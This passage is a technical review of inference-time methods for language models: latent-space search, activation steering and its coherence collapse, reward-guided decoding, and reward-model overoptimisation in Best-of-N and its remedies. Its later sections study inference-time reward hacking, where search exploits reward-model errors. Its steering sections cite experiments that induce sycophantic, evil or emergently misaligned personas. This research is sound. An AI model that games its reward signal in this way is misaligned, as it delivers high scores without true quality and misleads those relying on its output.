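The researchers did not compare the finished text with what the policy would have written undisturbed. If an early flip turns "the goldfish was bold" into "the goldfish was cold", the policy may go on to write about shivering and winter. Those later words may not count as flips, because the policy would choose them anyway after "cold", so a text with a 10% flip rate can share almost nothing with the undisturbed one.

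The test also uses greedy decoding as its baseline, but ordinary samples depart from the top-ranked token too. When "bold" has a probability of 67%, ordinary sampling picks another token a third of the time. Text with a flip rate of 10% could therefore depart from the top token less often than an ordinary sample does. The flip rate also doesn't measure how unlikely the new tokens are. A token that was almost as likely as the top one counts the same as a token the policy would almost never use.

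The number of changed tokens also doesn't predict how much the quality changes. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) used problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, to compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning. The original model wrote the answers, but the trained version supplied the next token at positions where the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained version's own level. In the reverse experiment, using the original model's tokens at about 5% of positions brought the trained version back down to 8%. Most of these substitutes looked reasonable in context, and at such positions the trained version's most probable token was usually among the original's top three.

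*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. The researchers added random noise to the vectors a model was trained to reason in, then had it write computer programs. At the strongest noise, the share of programs that matched the original text exactly fell from 97% to 28%, but the share of problems solved fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. No score guided this noise, whereas the tokens in the Qwen experiment came from a model trained to get answers right. Neither team tested a latent-space search. Still, given both results, a low flip rate is only weak evidence that a text is safe to score, and a high one is only weak evidence that it is bad.

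### Normal on average, odd in places

Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, is a common measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Because it is an average, a text can have low perplexity despite a few very improbable tokens if most of the others are predictable.

Suppose an ordinary sample of 128 tokens averages 1 nat per token. A search produces another text of the same length, in which 13 tokens are flips to words with a probability of 0.02. Each flip has a surprisal of 3.9 nats. The other 115 tokens are the policy's top choices, and we assume that these average 0.4 nats:

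13 × 3.9 + 115 × 0.4 ≈ 97 nats

The searched text is less surprising in total than the ordinary sample. The table adds two further cases under the same assumptions:

| Text of 128 tokens | Total surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 128 nats | 2.72 |
| 13 tokens with probability 0.02, the rest top choices | 97 nats | 2.13 |
| 2 tokens with probability one in a million, the rest top choices | 78 nats | 1.84 |
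| Top choices throughout | 51 nats | 1.49 |

Greedy decoding makes this possible. An ordinary sample includes somewhat unlikely tokens throughout, while the searched text uses the most likely token at 115 positions, which leaves room for very unlikely tokens at the other 13. Those flips would need an average surprisal of 6.3 nats, or a probability of about one in 550, for the total surprisal to reach that of the ordinary sample.

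The coherence score that Zhu and colleagues use in Soft Reasoning has the same weakness because it sums log-probabilities over the whole answer. It would give the text with 13 flips −97 and the ordinary sample −128, ranking the text with flips higher. A perplexity filter would need to check individual tokens or short stretches to catch the flips.

Unlikely tokens occur by chance in ordinary samples, but a search keeps the ones that accompany a high score. If the reward model overrates a certain flourish, the search can put it in a few places in a poem and leave the rest bland.

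### What the finished texts look like

Kanai and colleagues compared the texts from AISP and Best-of-N on two simple measures, repetition and similarity to the prompt. To measure repetition, they multiplied the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences, so that 1 means no repeats. AISP's texts were less repetitive than those from Best-of-N with truncated sampling in 8 of 12 combinations of policy, reward model and prompt set. The researchers used a sentence-embedding model to measure the similarity between the prompt and the answer, which they call coherence, though it is closer to relevance. AISP and Best-of-N never differed by more than 0.03 in similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

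These results are direct evidence that AISP's output, at the tested settings, did not generally drift off topic or fall into repetitive loops, as text can under stronger interventions. Neither measure would detect invented facts or an ingratiating tone.

LatentSeek's texts can be visibly strange because neighbouring tokens may clash, as in "Let we multiply". Li and colleagues warn that the output "may be incoherent and semantically ungrounded". They also found that LatentSeek often reached the correct answer through intermediate reasoning that human readers could not follow. They take this as a sign that a language model's best reasoning need not resemble a human's. A reward model trained on readable solutions would have few similar examples to help it judge such an answer.

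## When do steering and guided decoding make text incoherent?

Clashing words, like those from LatentSeek, are a mild fault. Stronger interventions can cause coherence collapse, in which the policy repeats itself, stops after a few words or writes nonsense.

Most of the evidence comes from steering, which adds a fixed direction to the policy's hidden states to bring out or suppress a trait. A developer who wants cheerful poems might take the average difference between the hidden states for cheerful and gloomy text, multiply it by a number called the strength, and add the result while the policy writes. The developer picks the direction and strength beforehand rather than searching for high reward, and no scorer rejects bad poems. Steering experiments therefore show how far the hidden states can be moved before the text becomes incoherent, but not how far a latent-space search would move them.

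### Leaving the region of normal hidden states

The leading explanation is that text becomes incoherent when a push moves a hidden state too far from the states that normal text produces. Those states seem to gather in a small part of the space of possible states. This region is often called the activation manifold, and the later layers learned to process states from it. A small push leaves a state in or near the region, but a large push creates one unlike any that the later layers processed in training, so their response is unpredictable.

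Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that every hidden state has a validity between 0 and 1, which expresses how well the remaining layers can handle it and falls with distance from the normal region. For a positive strength m, the average validity is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered state lies in the normal region, L₊ sets how far the state can move before validity drops much, and p₊ sets how steeply validity drops. Negative strengths have their own three constants, because steering a policy may reduce validity sooner in one direction than in the other.

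If m₊ is 0, L₊ is 9 and p₊ is 2, validity is 81% at a strength of 1, 25% at 3 and 7% at 5. However, the formula doesn't require m₊ to be near zero. If m₊ were 3 instead, the formula would give an unsteered state a validity of only 25%.

To test the formula, Xu and colleagues used pairs of prepared answers that differ in the trait, such as a glowing and a scathing restaurant review. Preference is how much more probable the policy finds the answer with the trait. Utility is the total probability it gives to the two answers. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

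utility = β·D(m) + b

preference = (α·m + β′)·D(m) + b′

The α·m term is the intended effect of steering. While D(m) stays near 1, preference rises linearly with strength. As D(m) falls, it weakens this effect and also lowers utility. The researchers fitted these curves to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B under steering and two kinds of weight change, and in most cases the curves explained more than 95% of the variation.

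These fits are weaker evidence for the geometric explanation than they seem. The utility curve has eight adjustable constants, enough to match many smooth curves with a single peak. Xu and colleagues also assumed that distance from the normal region grows with steering strength, and did not measure it. Utility also depends on the probabilities that the steered policy assigns to two prepared answers. Both may be low because the policy is about to write gibberish, or because it would write a different but good review. The formula describes well how utility falls as steering gets stronger, but the geometric explanation remains a hypothesis.

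If the hypothesis is right, it applies to some latent-space searches more than others. GradCuit adds its offset halfway through the network, so half the layers process altered states, and the policy reuses those layers' results when it writes later tokens. In AISP, only the output layer receives the noise, and the policy computes the next pre-logit from the chosen tokens alone. Large noise can still make the policy choose an absurd word and continue from it, but it does not feed altered hidden states into later layers. AISP should therefore be less prone to this kind of collapse, though the steering experiments did not test that.

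### Direction and length

Adding a vector to a hidden state changes both its direction and its length. Some steering methods turn the state towards the desired trait and then restore its original length, on the theory that this disturbs the policy less. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the theory by controlling the two separately. They replaced each hidden state with

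y = β·r·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v)

where r is the original length, s is the direction of the trait, and v is the direction of everything else in the state, at right angles to s. The number γ sets how closely the new state points towards the trait. At β = 1 the length stays the same, and at β = 1.2 it grows by a fifth.

The experiments covered seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and traits such as positive sentiment and truthfulness. The direction of the hidden state carried nearly all the information about the trait. For one Llama model, a simple classifier recognised the sentiment of film-review sentences 92.5% of the time from the full hidden state, 92.4% from its direction alone and 53.4%, close to chance, from its length alone.

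Length mattered for a different reason. The researchers measured the steered models' perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and divided it by the unsteered models' perplexity:

| γ | Perplexity ratio, original length | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At the strongest setting, γ = 0.7, lengthening the state cut the ratio from 151.8 to 83.5 and changed the results on the trait tests little, so keeping the length fixed is not always safer. But a ratio of 83.5 still means a badly damaged model, and turning the state less helps far more than lengthening it. At the original length, reducing γ to 0.5 improved both fluency and control, cutting the ratio to 7.98 and raising the average gain on the trait tests from 3.5 to 6.7 percentage points.

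Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that keeping the state's length fixed leaves too little room for information unrelated to the trait. At γ = 0.7, the part of the state unrelated to the trait has √(1 − 0.49), or 71%, of the total length. Stretching the whole state by a fifth raises this to 86% of the original length. They did not test this explanation directly.

Another of their experiments kept γ and the length fixed but rotated the unrelated part of the state by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 15–21% when the rotation was in a random direction and by 32–43% when it was along the directions in which hidden states vary most. Normal states are already spread widely along those directions, so if only distance from the normal region mattered, rotating along them would probably have raised perplexity less. The damage therefore seems to depend also on how heavily later layers rely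 on the direction that changes, though each figure comes from only two runs. AISP's KL penalty depends only on the length of the added vector, so it cannot distinguish between these directions.

### How suddenly text breaks down

Steered text can become incoherent over a narrow range of steering strengths. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered the first 16 of Qwen3.5-27B's 64 layers along the average difference in hidden states between the original model and a copy trained on insecure code. The steered model answered 313 prompts at each strength, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's coherence from 0 to 100, with scores above 50 counting as coherent. All 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 (20%) were at strength 3 and 4 (1%) at strength 5. The average scores at these strengths were 94, 26 and 4. One answer at strength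 3 began with the same formatting marker four times, and one at strength 5 began with a line-break marker followed by markers that normally end a text.

Steering at a strength of 3 does not always make text incoherent. When Cao and colleagues used a direction derived from secure code at that strength in layers 22 to 25, all 313 answers were coherent. The strength multiplies vectors of different lengths, so the same strength can steer the model by different amounts. The comparison changed both the direction and the layers, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

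*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* reports two kinds of failure in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: repetition collapse, in which the text loops, and truncation collapse, in which it ends too soon. Contrastive activation addition is the usual method of deriving a direction from contrasting examples, such as the cheerful and gloomy texts. Across seven behaviours, collapse began abruptly, and its onset depended on the steering strength, the behaviour, and whether steering strengthened or weakened that behaviour.

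In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. They found a similar asymmetry, with coherence falling earlier and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they suppressed it. This fits the geometric account, because an extreme persona lies further from the models' usual behaviour than a neutral one.

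*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) lists several explanations for repetition in unsteered text, including a feedback effect in which each repeat makes the next more likely. If the same effect occurs in steered text, steering would only have to start the repetition, which could help explain why slightly stronger steering sometimes ruins the rest of a text.

### Steering fewer tokens or fewer parts

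Researchers have reduced collapse by restricting where steering acts. In the Llama study of repetition and truncation, steering only the early tokens caused fewer collapses and kept most of the intended effect. Izawa and colleagues confined steering to three attention heads, small components that move information between token positions. This preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They argue that the residual stream carries much information unrelated to the persona, so steering it also amplifies noise. This explanation differs from the geometric one, but both could be true.

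A third approach leaves most tokens unsteered. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to instruct Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. One method added the same vector at every token. Two others changed the hidden state only when it was on the wrong side of a learned boundary.

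All three methods largely restored the desired trait. But over conversations of 5 or 10 turns, the uniform method caused a lot of repetition, both within and between replies, while the selective methods caused much less. The researchers had chosen settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence in single replies, so the uniform method passed this single-reply check but still failed in longer conversations. AISP's texts stop at 128 tokens, which leaves little room for such slow failures to appear.

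LatentSeek also limits its edits, changing only the opening of the answer, and Soft Reasoning changes only one embedding. The steering results support limiting edits, but they do not show that a search can safely edit more tokens if it picks them by reward. Herbster and colleagues chose tokens by how far each token's hidden state had drifted from the desired trait, not by a score for the finished text.

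### Tests that miss the damage

A steered model can keep its knowledge and still write badly. Izawa and colleagues measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. Steering changed accuracy by at most 0.5% for every persona except one that makes up facts, even at strengths that had already badly degraded the models' open-ended answers. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only after coherence had collapsed.

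Perplexity was no better at detecting incoherence. The researchers measured how predictable each steered answer was to the unsteered model. For Qwen, perplexity worsened about equally whether they amplified or suppressed a persona, although coherence fell much more sharply with amplification. For Llama, perplexity worsened roughly in step with coherence. Some of the mismatch may come from the coherence score, since the judge model also checked for made-up facts, which can be fluent. The result still counts against using average perplexity as the only filter on a search's candidates.

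Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, obtained a very different MMLU result. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's internal features. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions under 14 such requests. For comparison, the researchers also ran the models without any request and with the request simply added to the prompt. A judge model rated coherence on a scale up to 5:

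| Model | Method | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | No request | 64.1% | 4.6 |
| Llama-8B | Request in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.6 |
| Llama-8B | Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.2 |
| Llama-70B | No request | 85.5% | 4.9 |
| Llama-70B | Request in the prompt | 86.9% | 4.9 |
| Llama-70B | Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.9 |

Auto Steer lowered Llama-8B's accuracy by about 18 percentage points compared with the unmodified model. The often-quoted drop from 66% to 46% compares Auto Steer with prompting. The requested style doesn't explain the loss, because asking for the same style in the prompt did no harm. The loss also varied greatly between styles, with accuracy at 60.8% for "concise" and 24.7% for "educational", which is about what guessing among four options would achieve.

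The models in this study had to write out their reasoning before answering, which probably explains much of the contrast with Izawa and colleagues' results. When a model only has to give a letter, its output can end before it becomes incoherent. Written reasoning runs to hundreds of tokens, and an error in one step can cause errors in the next. Sprejer and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the lost accuracy reflects broken formatting. The two studies also used different steering methods, so their results can't be compared directly.

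Larger models do not reliably withstand steering better than small ones. The 70-billion-parameter model lost less than the small one under Auto Steer, but in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiment, the strongest turn at fixed length multiplied the perplexity of their 70-billion-parameter model by 453, three times the average for all seven models.

Incoherent answers were usually wrong. In the Auto Steer study, the least coherent answers were right only 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent. The correlation across individual answers was only about 0.3, so incoherence is a useful warning sign, but judging coherence is a poor substitute for checking the answer. In an extreme case, LatentSeek produced garbled solutions that were still correct.

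### ARGS: a reward at every token

Unlike steering, guided decoding uses a reward or value estimate to change which tokens the policy picks as it writes. ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search) does this with an ordinary reward model. At each position, it takes the policy's most probable next tokens, appends each one to the text so far, and scores each resulting fragment with the reward model. It then multiplies each score by a weight w, adds the product to that token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total.

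Suppose the policy has written "the goldfish was" and gives "bold" a logit of 2, "cold" 1 and "old" 0. The reward model scores the text with each word added, giving −3, −1 and −4. ARGS multiplies each reward score by a weight w and adds it to the word's logit. With w = 1, the totals are −1, 0 and −4, so ARGS picks "cold". With the 32 candidate tokens per position that Kanai and colleagues allowed, a 128-token answer requires 4,096 reward-model scores.

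Almost all of those scores are for unfinished text. Reward models learn from comparisons of complete answers, so a poem that breaks off after four words is unlike their training data, and small differences in score between such fragments may mean nothing. Kanai and colleagues attribute ARGS's poor results in their tests to this mismatch. A reward model trained to judge individual tokens would suit the method better, but it would usually need extra training. An early mistake can also compound, because every later fragment the reward model scores contains it.

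The table gives the average UltraRM scores that Kanai and colleagues report for prompts from SHP, a dataset of human preferences. RE-Control is another guided method, which relies on a learned value function. Scores are comparable only within a row:

| Policy | Best-of-N | AISP | RE-Control | ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −2.38 | −1.39 | −9.28 | −3.94 |
| Vicuna 7B | −1.78 | −1.46 | −5.67 | −11.97 |
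| Gemma 3 4B | −3.43 | −2.39 | −9.97 | −7.08 |

ARGS did worst with Vicuna, where the average similarity between prompt and answer was 0.066, compared with 0.658 for Best-of-N. A value so close to zero means that the answers had almost nothing to do with the prompts. But with Llama 3, ARGS came within 1.6 points of Best-of-N and clearly beat RE-Control.

This similarity score reflects relevance, not fluency. A fluent essay on tax law would score low as a reply to the goldfish prompt, while a jumble of words about goldfish could score high. The repetition measure that Kanai and colleagues use has the opposite strengths. Take the line "the goldfish swam with joy", repeated 40 times, and count each word as a token. It contains only five distinct sequences of two tokens, five of three and five of four, so the measure comes to:

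5/199 × 5/198 × 5/197 ≈ 0.00002

The repetition measure detects this loop, although the text is on topic. A poem that stops after "The goldfish swam happily" would score a perfect 1 because nothing repeats. The jumble of goldfish words could pass both tests, so AISP's good results on those tests do not rule out every kind of incoherence.

The ARGS figures are also weak evidence of how the method performs when its developers run it, because Kanai and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own. They tuned it by choosing the weight w, between 0.00001 and 1,000, that gave the highest reward on ten training prompts. At the bottom of that range, the reward model has practically no influence and ARGS becomes plain greedy decoding. Tuning should therefore have avoided a collapse caused by too much guidance, unless greedy decoding scored just as badly or the ten prompts were unrepresentative.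 A setup problem could also explain the result.

UltraRM guided ARGS token by token, yet it scored the finished Vicuna answers about 10 points below those from Best-of-N. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with that deficit would win about one in 27,000 comparisons. UltraRM's scores on partial answers had misdirected the decoding, but the failure was visible in its scores on complete answers. This was not overoptimisation, since the final reward was low.

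AISP and Best-of-N score only complete texts, so they would have discarded these answers in favour of almost any ordinary sample. Steering doesn't filter its outputs this way, which is one reason its collapse rates probably overstate the risk for a search guided by a reward model. But the filter works only when the reward model gives damaged text a low score, and the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues tested did not always do so.

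## Why can a stronger search make the reward score less reliable?

A reward model can be accurate on most answers and still be wrong about the one that wins. Each answer's score r is its true quality q plus an error e:

r = q + e

An answer can score highest because it is good, because the reward model overestimates its quality, or both. Picking the highest score therefore tends to favor overestimated answers, and the more candidates a program compares, the larger the overestimates it can find. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

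Overoptimisation begins when a higher score no longer brings higher true quality. How soon that happens depends on which candidates have the large errors.

### A thousand goldfish poems

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 goldfish poems. Of these, 990 are typical. Their true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors on them average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are odd, unlike anything in the model's training data. Their true quality averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors on them average 0 with a standard deviation of 5. Within each group, quality and error are independent and normally distributed.

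The typical poems' scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. The highest of 990 normal draws lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best typical poem scores about 3.6. To find how much of that is quality, we can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

expected q = mean q + (r − mean r) × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

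The fraction is 1/1.25, or 80%, so the poem's true quality is about 2.9. The score is too high by about 0.7, but the poem is still excellent.

The odd poems' scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. The highest-scoring of ten is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of −1, at about 6.8. Only 1/26 of its distance above the mean reflects quality, so its true quality is about −0.7. An odd poem wins about 86% of the time.

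The table repeats the calculation for other pool sizes, always with 1% odd poems:

| Typical poems | Odd poems | Chance that an odd poem wins | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 23% | 1.6 |
| 990 | 10 | 86% | −0.2 |
| 9,900 | 100 | Almost 100% | −0.5 |
| 99,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | −0.4 |

The quality of a single random poem averages about 0, so choosing from 100 poems is a clear improvement, but choosing from 1,000 is slightly worse than picking one at random. In the last row, quality rises slightly again because the top scorer among so many odd poems tends to be slightly better as well as lucky. Getting back to 0 would take millions of odd poems.

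If all the poems were typical, the winner's quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed noise makes a score less informative, but true quality still rises with the score. They attribute a fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, like the odd poems here.

### Do errors on odd text cancel out?

The example assumes that the reward model overrates odd poems as often as it underrates them, which may be too pessimistic. If it underrated them by 10 points on average, with the same spread, the ten odd poems would win only about 2% of the time. Similarly, random gibberish would rarely win if the reward model reliably scored it low.

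The protection weakens as odd text becomes more common. If 500 of the 1,000 poems were odd, one of them would win about 70% of the time despite the 10-point handicap. A latent-space search can raise the share of odd text because each round starts from text that scored well earlier. The reward model could also tend to score odd text too high, as several leading reward models did with the unpunctuated answers.

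There is a little evidence on whether large errors are more often too high or too low. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. These strings are about equally worthless, so nearly all the variation in their scores must be error. The scores had a slightly longer tail on the high side. For 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the longer tail was on the low side. Both results come from one reward model, and random tokens are much stranger than anything AISP is known to return, so it is still a rough guess that the errors are symmetric.

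Kwa and colleagues also prove that the effect of stronger selection depends on how common extreme errors are. Suppose quality and error are independent, and we keep only answers that score above a threshold. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of the remaining answers falls back to that of unselected answers. If extreme errors are rare enough, as in a normal distribution, average quality rises without limit. The scores on the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, which Kwa and colleagues take as a sign that extreme errors are rare.

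The theorem offers only limited reassurance. All the errors in the poem example are normally distributed too, and the winner's quality still fell below zero. The theorem does not cover the mixed pool because it assumes that quality and error are independent, and the odd poems are both worse and harder to score. It also describes the limit as the threshold keeps rising, while a real search stops after perhaps a thousand candidates.

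### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against the smaller models with either Best-of-N or reinforcement learning and tracked the gold score.

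The gold score rose and then fell. For Best-of-N, it followed

gold score = d · (α − β·d), where d = √KL

The constant α sets the initial climb and β the later decline. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the height and quadruples the KL divergence at which the decline begins. The researchers chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

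Larger reward models reached higher gold scores and had a smaller β, which the paper interprets as greater robustness. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using a policy with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

These experiments measure only how much a small reward model's scores differ from a large one's. If both models overrate confident nonsense, the error won't show up in the gold score.

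Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to test how much extra training data helps. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score that Best-of-N reached with each. With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97–99% of the variation, though log M fitted almost as well. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

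Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple model in which the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence from the policy, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to the prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the policy cannot raise this limit. At AISP's estimated 90.6 nats, that threshold corresponds to at least 10³⁹ comparisons. This number is not a realistic estimate, because the model assumes that comparing some answers gives no information about any others, whereas real reward models generalise.

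### Why Best-of-N can get worse

Huang and colleagues explain the decline without assuming any particular distribution of errors. They start from ε, the square root of the reward model's average squared error on ordinary samples. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely, so the average squared error on its winners is at most N·ε². The average size of the error is then at most ε√N. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for N = 100. For N = 10,000 it is 1, which is the whole scale.

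A small N has the opposite problem, since the sample may contain no good answers. How many samples are needed depends on coverage, which describes how readily the policy produces the answers we want. Huang and colleagues measure it by comparing the policy π with an ideal policy π*:

C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from π*

If the ideal policy draws only from the best tenth of the policy's ordinary answers, C is 10. A larger C means worse coverage. The loss, meaning how far Best-of-N's true quality falls short of the ideal policy's, is then at most about

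C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N·ε²)

This limit holds up to a constant factor once N is large enough. If the constant is 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.56 for N = 100, 0.31 for N = 440 and 1.00 for N = 10,000. A larger N lets the search find better answers but also weakens the only restraint on finding errors.

For any sufficiently large N, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which Best-of-N loses about as much as the second term allows, √(N·ε²). The overrated answers in these cases are rare under the policy, like the odd poems. Best-of-N could lose much less with a reward model whose errors lie among common answers.

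### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to separate settings. The program draws N ordinary samples and assigns each a weight:

weight = max(0, (r − s) / b)

The user sets b, and the program calculates the cut-off s that makes the weights average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

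Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and equal numbers of poems score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.65 and the weights are 0, 0, 1.5 and 2.5, so the program returns a poem scoring 0.9 62.5% of the time and one scoring 0.8 37.5% of the time. With b = 0.5, it returns poems from the four groups 5%, 20%, 35% and 40% of the time. Best-of-N would always choose a poem scoring 0.9. At b = 0.1, even a poem with a perfect score would have a weight of 3.5, so no poem can become more than about 3.5 times as likely, however many the program draws.

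The best choice of b is ε/√C, which limits the loss to at most √(C·ε²), up to a constant. No method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a better rate. With the constant again set to 1, the limit in the numerical example is about 0.03, compared with 0.31 for Best-of-N at its best N. In practice nobody knows C or ε, so users must tune b.

The researchers tested the method on GSM8K with the policy Phi-3-Mini and N = 8,192. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the unmodified policy:

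| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism mattered most with OASST, the smallest and weakest of the four reward models, where Best-of-N made results worse. Pessimism made no clear difference with the two strongest models. The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best b they found but did not tune N for Best-of-N.

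Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, object that InferenceTimePessimism stops improving too early when the reward model is reliable. Their method uses the top scores for each prompt to decide how to select, acting more like Best-of-N when near-maximum scores are rare and more like InferenceTimePessimism when they are common. In tests with up to 1,024 samples, it reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided Best-of-N's late decline.

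All these methods treat answers with the same score the same way. Another kind of pessimism lowers each answer's score according to how uncertain that score is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this can beat Best-of-N in a simplified setting.

### When the fall is inevitable

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ask when true quality must rise and then fall as the search gets stronger. They replace each reward score with u, the fraction of ordinary samples that score no higher. For a given N, the average true quality of best-of-N's output then depends only on how true quality varies with u.

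Suppose true quality is u − u⁹⁹. It climbs almost in step with the percentile until about the 95th, then plunges to 0 at the very top. Under Best-of-N, the average of uᵏ is N/(N + k), so the winner's average quality is

N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 99)

This is 0.49 for one sample, 0.82 for ten, 0.49 for 100 and 0.09 for 1,000. The reward model ranks about 95% of the answers correctly, but with many samples, the selected answer almost always comes from the remaining 5% or so.

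As N grows, the winner's true quality has at most one turning point if true quality, plotted against percentile, rises and then falls only once. In that case, a decline at the top of the ranking means the winner's quality must fall at large N. Whether it rises first depends on how far up the ranking the decline begins. Khalaf and colleagues state that the winner's quality has at most one turning point for any bounded true quality, which is too general. In the poem example, the winner's quality rises, falls and then slowly rises again, and capping quality at some high value would not change this.

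Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds the turning point, the N at which average true quality stops rising. It converts the reward scores in a calibration set to percentiles, then uses them with true-quality scores for the same answers to solve for N. In the example above, it would give N = 10. It can also tune soft Best-of-N, which picks among the samples at random but gives those with high scores a better chance.

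In one test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the reward model's ranking wrong for only the top 5%. Once N reached about 50, tuned soft Best-of-N had roughly 10% higher true reward than ordinary Best-of-N. In another test, they trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, and in some runs the best choice was not to use the small model.

HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs a calibration set with true-quality scores, which might come from human raters or a stronger but slower judge. The chosen N is also an average over the calibration prompts, so it may be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

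### What carries over to latent-space search

The guarantees for Best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism assume that the program draws all its candidates independently from the policy before scoring any of them. AISP violates this assumption from its second round onward, so Kanai and colleagues' 1,024 candidates are not equivalent to 1,024 independent samples from the policy.

One step in Huang and colleagues' proof does apply to any method. It shows that the reward model's average absolute error on the returned texts is at most about √(C′·ε²), where C′ is the average, over those texts, of the ratio between a text's probability under the method and its probability under the policy. For Best-of-N, C′ is at most N. At AISP's estimated 90.6 nats, C′ is at least about 10³⁹, so the bound is too large to be useful, but this is not evidence that the actual errors are large.

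A developer could still apply InferenceTimePessimism's weights to AISP's 1,024 texts. This would limit how strongly the final choice favours high scores, but the search would already have shaped the pool of texts. If every poem from the later rounds contains the same flourish that the reward model overrates, even a cautious choice among those poems will have it.

In principle, the program could correct for this exactly by using the Gaussian formula to give less weight to noise that the unmodified search would rarely produce. But after an average of 32 noise vectors has moved the search by about 8,200 nats, a typical correction factor is around e⁻⁸²⁰⁰, so the program would in effect discard every round after the first.

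HedgeTune's basic idea is easier to adapt. A developer could run AISP on prompts with known answers or human ratings, measure true quality after each round, and stop where it peaks. The formula for N would not apply. No theorem guarantees that quality peaks only once, so the developer would have to measure it over the full range of rounds.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results are more encouraging. Like AISP, reinforcement learning builds each step on the last, and it used far more KL divergence than Best-of-N to reach the same gold score. But at equal reward-model scores, the two methods' gold scores were much closer, and reinforcement learning's eventually peaked higher. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods, because some changes increase it without affecting either score. Much of AISP's noise probably has this effect.

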